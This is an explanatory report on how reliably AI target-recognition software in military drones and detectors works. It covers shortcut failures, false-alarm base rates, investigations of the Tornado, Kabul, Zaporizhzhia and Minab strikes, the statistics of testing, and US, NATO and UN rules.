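A second popular story, from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, is about Squad X, a DARPA programme whose software was meant to detect people. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, reports that Marines took only a day to work out that the best way to approach it was not to look human. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the detector stood in the middle of a roundabout and eight Marines took part, two of whom somersaulted for 300 metres while two others hid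 under a cardboard box, giggling. The published extract attributes all this to a man identified only as "Phil".

The account fits what Geirhos and colleagues found about shortcuts. Software trained on people walking has not learned to detect a person who rolls, whereas a human guard would probably find a moving box suspicious. But the account is one person's recollection and gives no detection rate for people who walked up normally. It also describes only people the detector missed, so it is little evidence of how often the detector would have mistaken an ordinary box for a person.

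### Following a target and choosing one

Most drones in Ukraine were still remotely piloted in 2024, Scharre said in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave after visiting the country, though machine-guided drones there are often cited as proof that recognition now works in combat. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, says in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons have "last-mile autonomy". If jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, the drone continues to the target without its pilot.

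If the pilot has already picked the target, the software only has to follow it, which it can do by searching each new frame for the patch that best matches the one the pilot marked. This works the same way whether the object is a tank or a dog. A high hit rate for such drones is therefore evidence that the software tracks targets well, but not that it can recognize them.

Tracking software can bring a large military gain by raising drones' hit rate, even if it gets no better at telling a tank from a tractor. In an invented example, jamming cuts the link on 60 of every 100 flights and all of those miss, while 30 of the other 40 hit. If tracking software lets half the jammed drones hit, the hit rate doubles from 30 to 60 per cent.

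Horowitz also describes a weapon that selects its own targets. It flies to an area, checks one object after another and strikes when it identifies one as a Russian tank. Each object it checks is another opportunity for error. If it mistakes 1 harmless object in 1,000 for a tank, and these errors are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of attacking something harmless by the time it has checked 1,000 objects in an area without tanks. Its hit rate could still be excellent if every strike that landed where the software aimed counted as a hit.

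A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times claims that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". This is a manufacturer's opinion, but the limits he puts on it are believable, because a large attack puts many real targets in view and leaves them little time to hide.

The clearest public example of a drone choosing its target is a January 2026 test at a range in Sweden, described in TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A BAE Systems drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had drawn the map it used, set the limits of the mission and started the system. A pilot with a continuous connection stood by but did not intervene.

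The result is impressive given Maven's trouble with snow, although a small drone near its target has a much better view than a satellite. It shows that detection, ranking and attack can all run on a small aircraft, but not how reliably. A drone that succeeds only one time in five could still succeed in a single demonstration, and TechRadar doesn't mention how many attempts there were. BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

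It is also unclear whether any of the objects were harmless. If all of them were military vehicles, the drone could have made a poor choice but not raised a false alarm. It would only have been ranking targets, such as a tank above a truck, which is a different task from recognising that a tractor is not a target.

American attempts to build weapons that choose their own targets have gone less smoothly. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones that the United States is developing. Software trained on a huge collection of images could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the developers struggled to fit it to different drones, and the algorithms arrived late. At sea, a drop of spray on a drone's only lens can interrupt tracking.

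People working on these weapons told her that they would accept more errors at sea than in a city. They argued that civilian ships would have had time to leave in wartime, so almost everything in a given area would be hostile. Base rates support this argument, since the same detector is far more precise where threats are common. But their conclusion depends on the civilians, and the Americans' own vessels, having left.

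### False alarms and the people who check them

Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, an area of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 incorrect detections. If an analyst needed 10 seconds to dismiss each one, dismissing them all would take almost 28 hours.

The analysts in Somalia gave up on the software after such a flood, much as Ratches had warned in 2011. The opposite reaction is to stop checking the software's conclusions. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" The software may have been right each time, so the remark doesn't prove carelessness. But Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds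 per decision.

Guards who watch an automated border have a harder version of this problem because real intruders may be extremely rare. Suppose a camera's software checks 2,000 movements a day, mostly deer, birds and blowing branches, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. It raises two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If one person crosses that year, the guards must distinguish that alarm from 730 false ones that looked much the same at the time. The system's operators can easily count the alarms, but to calculate the error rate they also need a count of the movements it correctly ignored.

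### The missing count of harmless objects

The closest published figure to a false-alarm rate for Maven is its ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. That would be 1 in 100 harmless objects if each square kilometre held 1,000 of them, or 1 in 1,000 if it held 10,000. Some of the ten may have been real military vehicles that Maven mislabelled.

Bloomberg's comparison of soldiers and software also leaves out false alarms. If "60 per cent" means the share of tanks found, and 10 of the 10,000 objects in the earlier example are tanks, the software finds six of them. Its usefulness then depends on how many of the other 9,990 objects it mistakes for tanks, and nobody has published that number.

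| Harmless objects wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 86% |

All three rows fit the statement that Maven identifies a tank 60 per cent of the time. It is also uncertain whether the soldiers do better than the software. Suppose the soldiers find 84 per cent of tanks and the software finds 60 per cent, but the soldiers mistake 1 in 1,000 harmless objects for a tank and the software only 1 in 10,000. Among 10 tanks and 10,000 harmless objects, the soldiers would on average miss 1.6 tanks and raise 10 false alarms, while the software would miss 4 and raise 1. The soldiers would be the better choice only if missing a tank were more than 3.75 times as bad as attacking something harmless.

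## Investigations of individual strikes

Investigators of a single strike can sometimes find out which step went wrong, which an accuracy percentage doesn't show. They can check whether the sensor recorded the object, what label the software gave it, whether the weapon went where its operators sent it, and what people did with the information.

Sensor errors are hard to trace because a missed object may leave no record. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, about 20 minutes after loudspeakers announced the all-clear. An Army review found that radar had not detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). That finding alone doesn't show whether the radar received no echo or its software discarded a weak one as clutter. The Army blacked out more than 50 pages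 of the report.

### The Tornado that fitted the rules

Investigators have explained one classification error in much more detail. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. A Patriot battery is an air-defence unit with a radar, computer, launchers and crew, not a mobile robot, and its computer used criteria that people had programmed rather than a trained neural network. But the case shows step by step how software can label a harmless object as a threat.

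The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The computer had based this label on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including its failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query to which aircraft reply automatically.

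The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many kinds available worldwide. The board of inquiry called the criteria "very broad" and thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent to the airfield.

Criteria written to cover every missile in the world were risky beside a busy airfield, because broad criteria cause more false alarms per real missile when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass the battery for every real missile, 1 in 100 has a dead transponder (the device that sends the IFF reply), and 1 in 20 of those descends like a missile. The computer would then label five friendly aircraft as missiles for every real missile. If tighter criteria fitted only 1 in 200 of the aircraft with dead transponders, the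 computer would mislabel one friendly aircraft for every two real missiles.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but not in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them might not have helped, since one power failure could have disabled both modes on the aircraft. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

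The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The person in the loop had little information beyond what the computer had already used.

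The American investigation put more emphasis on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials said the transponder's failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The two accounts are compatible, since the British board also thought a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the transponder failure explains only why this Tornado was at risk, and the broad criteria might have endangered any other aircraft that descended in the same way without replying.

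### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, Kramer (2026) cites Ukrainian officials and drone experts who said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick its exact target there by itself. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the drone's software had learned to recognise.

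Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones that struck the city had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said that the module in the fatal drone was not encrypted, and that they could view its stored terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of target it was meant to attack.

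Nvidia confirmed only that the New York Times's photographs showed a Jetson Orin. Reporters took those photographs inside two other drones that hadn't exploded, and the article doesn't show the wreckage of the fatal one. The rest is the Ukrainian side's account, which is plausible but comes from a country at war with Russia. The missing antennas make it very unlikely that a pilot controlled the drone by radio, but a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The strongest evidence for target recognition is therefore the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

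Even if the account is entirely correct, it does not document a misclassification. People chose propane tanks, a civilian object, as the class to attack, and no published evidence suggests that the software mistook something else for one. The drone failed to avoid a building, perhaps because its camera did not pick up the wall in time or its software misjudged the distance, but neither Kramer nor Meduza reports any images or confidence scores from the last seconds of the flight. With better navigation, the drone might have reached the propane tanks, and the strike could have killed more people.

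Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If so, its software may have had the same weakness as the rifle detector trained only on synthetic pictures. A simulated petrol station can show a propane tank from every angle but leave out the wall in front of it. This could explain the crash, but it has not been established.

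### Eight hours of video in Kabul

People make similar mistakes without a classifier. On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike on a car killed three men and seven children. People watching drone video had mistaken ordinary containers for explosives. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises a classified review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The summary states that the car, its contents and its occupant posed no risk to American forces, but it doesn't describe the containers.

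According to the review, the strike team relied mainly on its interpretation of intelligence and on watching the car and its occupants for eight hours. Said blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

Confirmation bias can make a long observation misleading. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a driver is an attacker or an aid worker, then watches the driver make ten stops that are equally likely for either. The likelihood ratio of each stop is 1, so the probability that the driver is an attacker should stay at 50 per cent. If the observer instead treats each stop as 1.5 times as likely for an attacker as for an aid worker, the odds grow to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the probability to 98 per cent. A team can therefore become more confident over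 eight hours of video that contains no evidence against the driver.

The team also had reason to fear missing a real threat. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. Under the rule given earlier, a more harmful miss justifies acting when a threat is less probable. Lowering the threshold makes sense when an attack is likely, but more harmless cars will then meet it.

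The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but CBS News quoted Said as saying that the team "100% did not pick up on the child". Software might have helped, as it did when Maven detected the shepherd within a second. According to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said also acknowledged that he had weeks to review data that the team had to judge within hours. The child may have been much harder to notice at the time than in a replay.

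Software would have helped less with the containers. A camera records only the outside of a closed container, which can look the same whether it holds explosives or something harmless. A classifier could correctly label it "container", and the team would still not know whether it was dangerous.

### An outdated label in Minab

In the deadliest of these cases, a database already contained the mistaken label. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least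 123 children.

Many people at first suspected that AI was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor in March, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance. A week earlier, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary finding that officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

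The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which therefore still listed the school as a military facility.

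The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats an earlier finding that targeting officials had used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, after the markings had appeared, so either the images were older than reported or the people using them failed to recognise the school.

Even a low rate of change can make a long target list dangerous. If 0.5 per cent of the sites on a list changed from military to civilian use each year (an invented figure), about 34 of every 1,000 would be wrongly listed as military after seven years. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that officers commonly worked with outdated images, but that these images and the initial intelligence were "just the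 start" of checking a target.

Later findings weaken the claim that people, not AI, were to blame. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this. Before the war, Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

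A warning from Maven might not have been enough, however. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school site before the strike. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

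There is no published finding that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building, so Albergotti's sources still appear to be right on that narrower point. His claim that AI would probably not have made the error is untested. Software that compares satellite images could have detected the new walls, but only if someone had given it a recent image and asked for the comparison. He reports that it was unclear whether anyone had.

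The full inquiry could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published its conclusions by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold them until after the elections. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Their conclusion concerns the duty to verify a target, whether people or software do it.

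### Whether recognition makes weapons safer

An artillery shell or unguided bomb hits whatever is there when it lands. Some experts quoted by Kramer therefore argue that future weapons should have to carry AI, because a weapon that can recognise objects, even imperfectly, could spare civilians whom an unguided one would hit.

The argument is strongest if the software can only call off a strike. Suppose civilians are in the target area in 10 of every 100 strikes, and the software detects them and aborts 8 of those strikes. Civilians would then be in danger in 2 strikes instead of 10. But if commanders ordered five times as many strikes because they considered the weapon safer, the number would return to 10. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which he believes have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but warns that automation could also produce deadly errors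 on a larger scale.

Better recognition protects civilians only if the people using the weapon want to spare them, because software that chooses targets can be used to find civilian objects as well as to avoid them. According to the Ukrainian account, it was used to find them in Zaporizhzhia.

The International Red Cross and human rights groups object to AI weapons that operate without a person in the loop. According to Kramer, such groups argue that these weapons leave robots to interpret international law when deciding what is a legitimate target. A more accurate classifier doesn't resolve this objection, because even if software identifies a propane tank correctly every time, the lawfulness of attacking it can depend on who uses the gas and who is standing nearby.

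The other cases show that a person in the loop isn't a sufficient safeguard. The Patriot crew had a minute and little independent information, the Kabul team had hours but misread what it saw, and in Minab the target went through a process with several stages of review. These failures are a reason to give people more time and better information, but they don't show that software could make the legal judgement instead. The Red Cross's objection is weakest against software that can only stop a strike, because a person must still decide that the strike is lawful.

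### From one strike to an error rate

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique". He was right that one strike can't establish how often such mistakes happen, but it can help explain their causes, and confirmation bias could affect any team that watches a suspect for hours.

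Investigators of a single incident can also make stronger claims about some causes than about others. In the Tornado case, the British board wrote that a Mode 4 reply "would have prevented" the engagement. The board thought a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft, and that a better view of the airspace would only have made the crew more likely to recognise it as friendly.

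As with the Maven figures, calculating an error rate would also require the number of harmless objects labelled correctly, in this case friendly aircraft. The published summary doesn't include that number.

Collecting more investigations would not solve this problem, because investigators don't choose cases at random. Ten deaths in a capital city attract reporters and a general's review, while a strike that kills one farmer in a remote valley may attract neither. If a Patriot crew holds fire and the symbol on the screen changes from a missile to an aircraft, there may be no inquiry.

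## How such systems are tested before use, and what the tests can prove

If an operator steers a robot or programs its route, testers know in advance what it should do, and the operator can shut it down if it strays. Weiss argued in IEEE Spectrum that testing is much harder once the robot makes its own decisions, because nobody can try every situation it might meet. She proposed simulations that reveal how a robot reaches a decision, trials on a bounded "playground", and statistically meaningful tests. Some developers and armed forces have adopted these ideas much more than others.

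She compared the simulations to a brain scan. Engineers would expose the robot's software to chosen conditions and watch what data it collects and how it processes them and uses them to decide. Engineers now do part of this, in the field as well as in simulation. In the Army's 2014 trial, for example, one run received a perfect score even though the robot's stored map showed a car and a barrel that did not exist. The steps inside a neural network are harder to follow because they consist of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced a label, like those van Woerden and colleagues made, are only a rough guide.

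A playground is an area with clear boundaries and safety limits where people and other robots interact with the test robot. Observers judge whether the robot behaves acceptably and don't need to know how it made each decision. Weiss wrote that developers often skipped this step in the rush to deploy. Judging by published trials, playgrounds are now the most widely used of her proposals. The mock towns where the Army tested its robots were playgrounds, and so was the Swedish range where, according to TechRadar, a drone struck a vehicle while a pilot stood by. Such trials expose gross faults safely, but the organisers decide what the robot will encounter.

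The least visible progress has been in making tests statistically meaningful. The 2014 and 2021 Army trials described earlier had between 12 and 25 runs each, far too few to measure how often a rare error occurs.

### How many trials a proof takes

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless objects, and testers show it n different ones. If its errors are independent, the probability that it raises no false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. After a test without errors, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any f that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for f gives, when n is large,

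upper limit on f ≈ 3/n

After 300 objects without an error, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. This limit is 3 divided by the number of objects tested, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.

In the earlier example of 10 threats among 10,000 objects, the false-alarm rate had to be no higher than 1 in 9,500 for 90 per cent of alarms to be real. To show this, testers must run the detector on about 28,500 different harmless objects without a false alarm. Testing for misses takes far fewer objects. If a detector is tested on 59 different threats and finds them all, testers can conclude with the same confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of threats like them.

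Published tests are often much smaller. Ciocarlan and colleagues tested their detector on only two photographs without a target. So few trials require the exact formula. Even if a detector raises no false alarm in either photograph, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 78 per cent of such images. If the Swedish drone's strike was its only attempt, the corresponding limit on its failure rate is 95 per cent.

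A test that allows no errors will also fail many good detectors. Testers can allow a few errors if they use more objects. The table gives the number of objects needed to show an error rate below 1 in 9,500, and the probability that a better detector passes.

| False alarms allowed | Different harmless objects needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 19,000 | If it is 1 in 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
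| 0 | 28,500 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 45,100 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 99,900 | 57% | over 99% |

A detector twice as good as required would therefore fail the shortest test 78 per cent of the time. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a much better detector or a much longer test.

The objects must be different because pictures of the same object tend to produce the same error. Suppose testers take 100 pictures of each of 285 objects, which makes 28,500 pictures. If the detector always gets either all or none of an object's pictures right, the test really contains 285 trials, and the limit is only about 1 in 95. If the errors are partly correlated, the effective number of trials is roughly

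n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pictures per object and ρ the correlation between errors on two pictures of the same object. With a ρ of 0.5 (an invented value), the 28,500 pictures are worth about 560 trials, and the limit is about 1 in 190. Different objects can share errors too. Thousands of bushes on one hillside may be the same species in the same light, so a detector that gets one right will probably get most of the others right.

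The limit also holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector has a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 9,500 in summer but flags 1 in 100 harmless objects when they are covered in snow. If snow covers a tenth of the objects the detector meets in use, its overall false-alarm rate is about 1 in 900. Precision in the earlier example then falls from 90 to about 46 per cent, even though the summer test was correct. More summer trials would tighten the summer limit but not reveal the problem with snow.

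### Scenes without a target

Testers can measure false alarms most directly by running the software where there are no threats. Every alarm is then false, so nobody has to draw boxes around objects. Ciocarlan and colleagues called for such tests after seeing the detector EFLNet's false alarms, described earlier. They thought the false alarms on trees might not be critical. For a ground robot in a wood, however, such alarms could be the main problem.

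The earlier example had 2,500 objects per square kilometre, so 28,500 objects would be spread over about 11 square kilometres. A robot that examines objects within 50 metres on either side of its path would have to drive about 114 kilometres to pass them all, which takes about 11 hours at 2.8 metres per second. A test in one landscape and season is therefore practical, and most of the work comes from repeating it in other landscapes and seasons.

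A detector that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score in a test area without threats, so testers also need scenes with threats. In the threat-free area, they must be sure that no threats are present, and they have to count or estimate the harmless objects to calculate the false alarm rate per object.

Tests should also count the number of false alarms, not just their total area. Pang and colleagues point out that the usual false-alarm measure for small infrared targets adds up the area of all false targets. One false target of 100 pixels therefore counts as much as 25 of 4 pixels each, although the smaller ones would give an operator 25 times as many alarms to check.

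### Erased objects and unfamiliar places

Erasing the vehicle or its surroundings is an easy way to detect a background shortcut, as the radar experiments showed. Shaya says this takes two extra training runs for each test setting and recommends publishing both results beside every accuracy figure. Researchers should also state how large an area they erased and, if the vehicles aren't centred, check whether a model can identify them from the position of the erased area alone.

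Erasing the background can reveal that a network depends on it, but the test doesn't measure how many errors that dependence will cause in use, because a robot will never meet a vehicle with a black square around it. The test can also miss shortcuts on the object itself. If every truck in the data has the same painted number, a network may learn to recognise the number, which stays visible when the background is erased.

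Testing in places and seasons that developers kept out of training comes closer to real use. In Shaya's change-of-scene test, scores were similar in all three kinds of new place, at 23.9 per cent at the factory, 22.2 per cent in the town and 20.0 per cent in woodland, so one unusually difficult place can't explain the low average.

Such tests are slow and expensive. Covering four seasons at one site takes a year, and any place kept for testing can't supply training data. The rule for trials without errors also applies to places, so a robot that works well in ten randomly chosen places could still fail in up to 26 per cent of similar ones.

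The test images also stop being a fair measure of accuracy if developers use them to choose between versions of the software. Ciocarlan and colleagues write that earlier infrared papers often did this, and they used separate images to choose their own versions. If 100 detectors were all truly 80 per cent accurate and made independent errors on 200 test images, for example, the best would score about 87 per cent by luck. Versions of one network make similar errors, so the gain from luck would usually be smaller. Keeping a final set of images secret from the developers avoids the problem, but only until they learn enough from the results to tune the software to those images.

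### Combinations of conditions

A detector that works in winter and in fog may still fail in winter fog. Covering every combination of four seasons, five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three distances, and both day and night would require testing 360 sets of conditions. Showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 9,500 in each set would require testing more than 10 million objects.

Software testers often run only enough combinations to cover every pair of conditions at least once. Here that takes at least 20, because season and terrain alone form 20 pairs, and a good plan needs few more. This makes the work manageable, but the tests can miss an error that requires three conditions at once, such as winter, fog and long range. The plan also leaves out any condition nobody thought to list.

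Conditions such as angle and distance are also difficult to test because they vary continuously, so testers have to choose steps. Shaya's radar angles were 15 degrees apart, so the experiment could not show how much accuracy falls between them. Smaller steps would measure this drop but multiply the number of combinations to test.

### Simulation checked against field data

A simulator can produce winter fog on demand and place a dog beside any bush. It can also repeat a scene with only one thing changed, which is hardly possible outdoors. A million simulated objects without an error would give an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 330,000, but only for simulated objects. Shaya notes that simulated and measured radar images still differ, and real heat and vegetation are also hard to reproduce.

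Engineers can check a simulator by recreating places where they have tested the robot and comparing the errors. If the simulator predicts 2 false alarms among 1,000 harmless objects and the robot raises 12, the simulator underestimates the false alarm rate by a factor of about 6. Agreement is harder to interpret. If neither produces an error among the 1,000 objects, the field test alone can't rule out an error rate as high as about 1 in 330. The simulator might be right that errors are much rarer, but 1,000 objects are too few to confirm it.

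Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. Building and checking a realistic simulator is expensive, but testers can use the failures they find in it to decide where to send the real robot.

### Monitoring and retesting after updates

Conditions change after a robot enters service, so its operators need to watch for signs that the test results no longer apply. Suppose the tests predict one false alarm a day, and one day the operators dismiss five. If the prediction still held, five or more would occur by chance on only about 0.4 per cent of days. The operators therefore have good reason to suspect a distribution shift, though the count doesn't show what changed.

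This kind of monitoring takes operators' time and relies on them to judge the alarms correctly. It also reveals very little about misses, because an undetected threat raises no alarm to check. It works only once the robot is in use, so an error may already have harmed someone by the time it is found.

Developers usually respond by retraining the software, as Maven's did after its trouble with snow. But retraining can change how the network classifies objects in every condition, so a version that does better in snow may do worse in woodland. Tests of the earlier version therefore can't prove how well the new one works. If developers released an update every month and tested each one on 28,500 new objects, they would need 342,000 objects a year.

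A cheaper method is to run the old and new versions of the software on the same stored images and examine every label that changed. This catches many cases where an update accidentally made recognition worse. But the images cover only conditions already recorded, and developers who use them for every update will gradually fit the software to those images.

### What US rules require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers the whole life of a weapon, from design through testing to use. It applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

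*Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2025), a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, quotes the directive's central requirement that hardware and software undergo rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Engineers run developmental tests while building a system, and ordinary troops use it in operational tests. The directive also requires developers to retest a weapon if they change it after its initial operational tests. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so two programmes could both comply with very different amounts of evidence.

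According to the U.S. Department of Defense, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless the weapons are specifically exempted. The news site Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of the department's directive on these weapons added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to guide them, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

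Definitions of autonomous weapons determine which weapons get the extra review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. There is no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that independently oversees operational tests to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. It can still insist on good tests, but it has fewer people to examine the plans and results. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS identifies as NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. The requirements described above come from the 2023 version.

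A revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document and whose report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if the software starts an action and a person only monitors it, testers also need to measure how often that person notices a mistake in time to stop it.

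The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senators Coons and Reed introduced in June, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. It would also make it Pentagon policy to maximise autonomy and AI. A law would be harder for a defense secretary to relax than a directive.

### NATO, Europe and the Geneva text

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing throughout a system's life and within explicitly defined uses. Defining the uses matters because a test result applies only to the conditions sampled. But the principles set no limits on error rates, and each member state applies them itself. The European Union's AI Act requires testing of high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

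In September 2026, governments meeting in Geneva accepted a non-binding text about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group that drafted the text adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* mentions no testing requirement. It describes late disputes about human judgement, on which Washington wanted flexibility, and criticism that states had weakened the definition and the measures to protect civilians.

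The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from the previous December, described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A rule based on that wording would cover the recognition software examined here, but a definition can't set how reliable the software must be. Turkey told the United Nations meeting that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards.

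States extended their work by two years at the convention's review conference in November. They agreed to "develop" an international pact after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, which the United States and Russia opposed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the outcome leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. For now, each government largely decides for itself how much testing is enough.

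### Rapid fielding or fuller testing

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that by the time a weapon finishes a long test programme, the war it was built for may have changed. Hegseth made this case on 30 September 2026, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Soldiers can also die for lack of weapons that shoot down drones while testers wait for conditions such as winter fog. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for these weapons.

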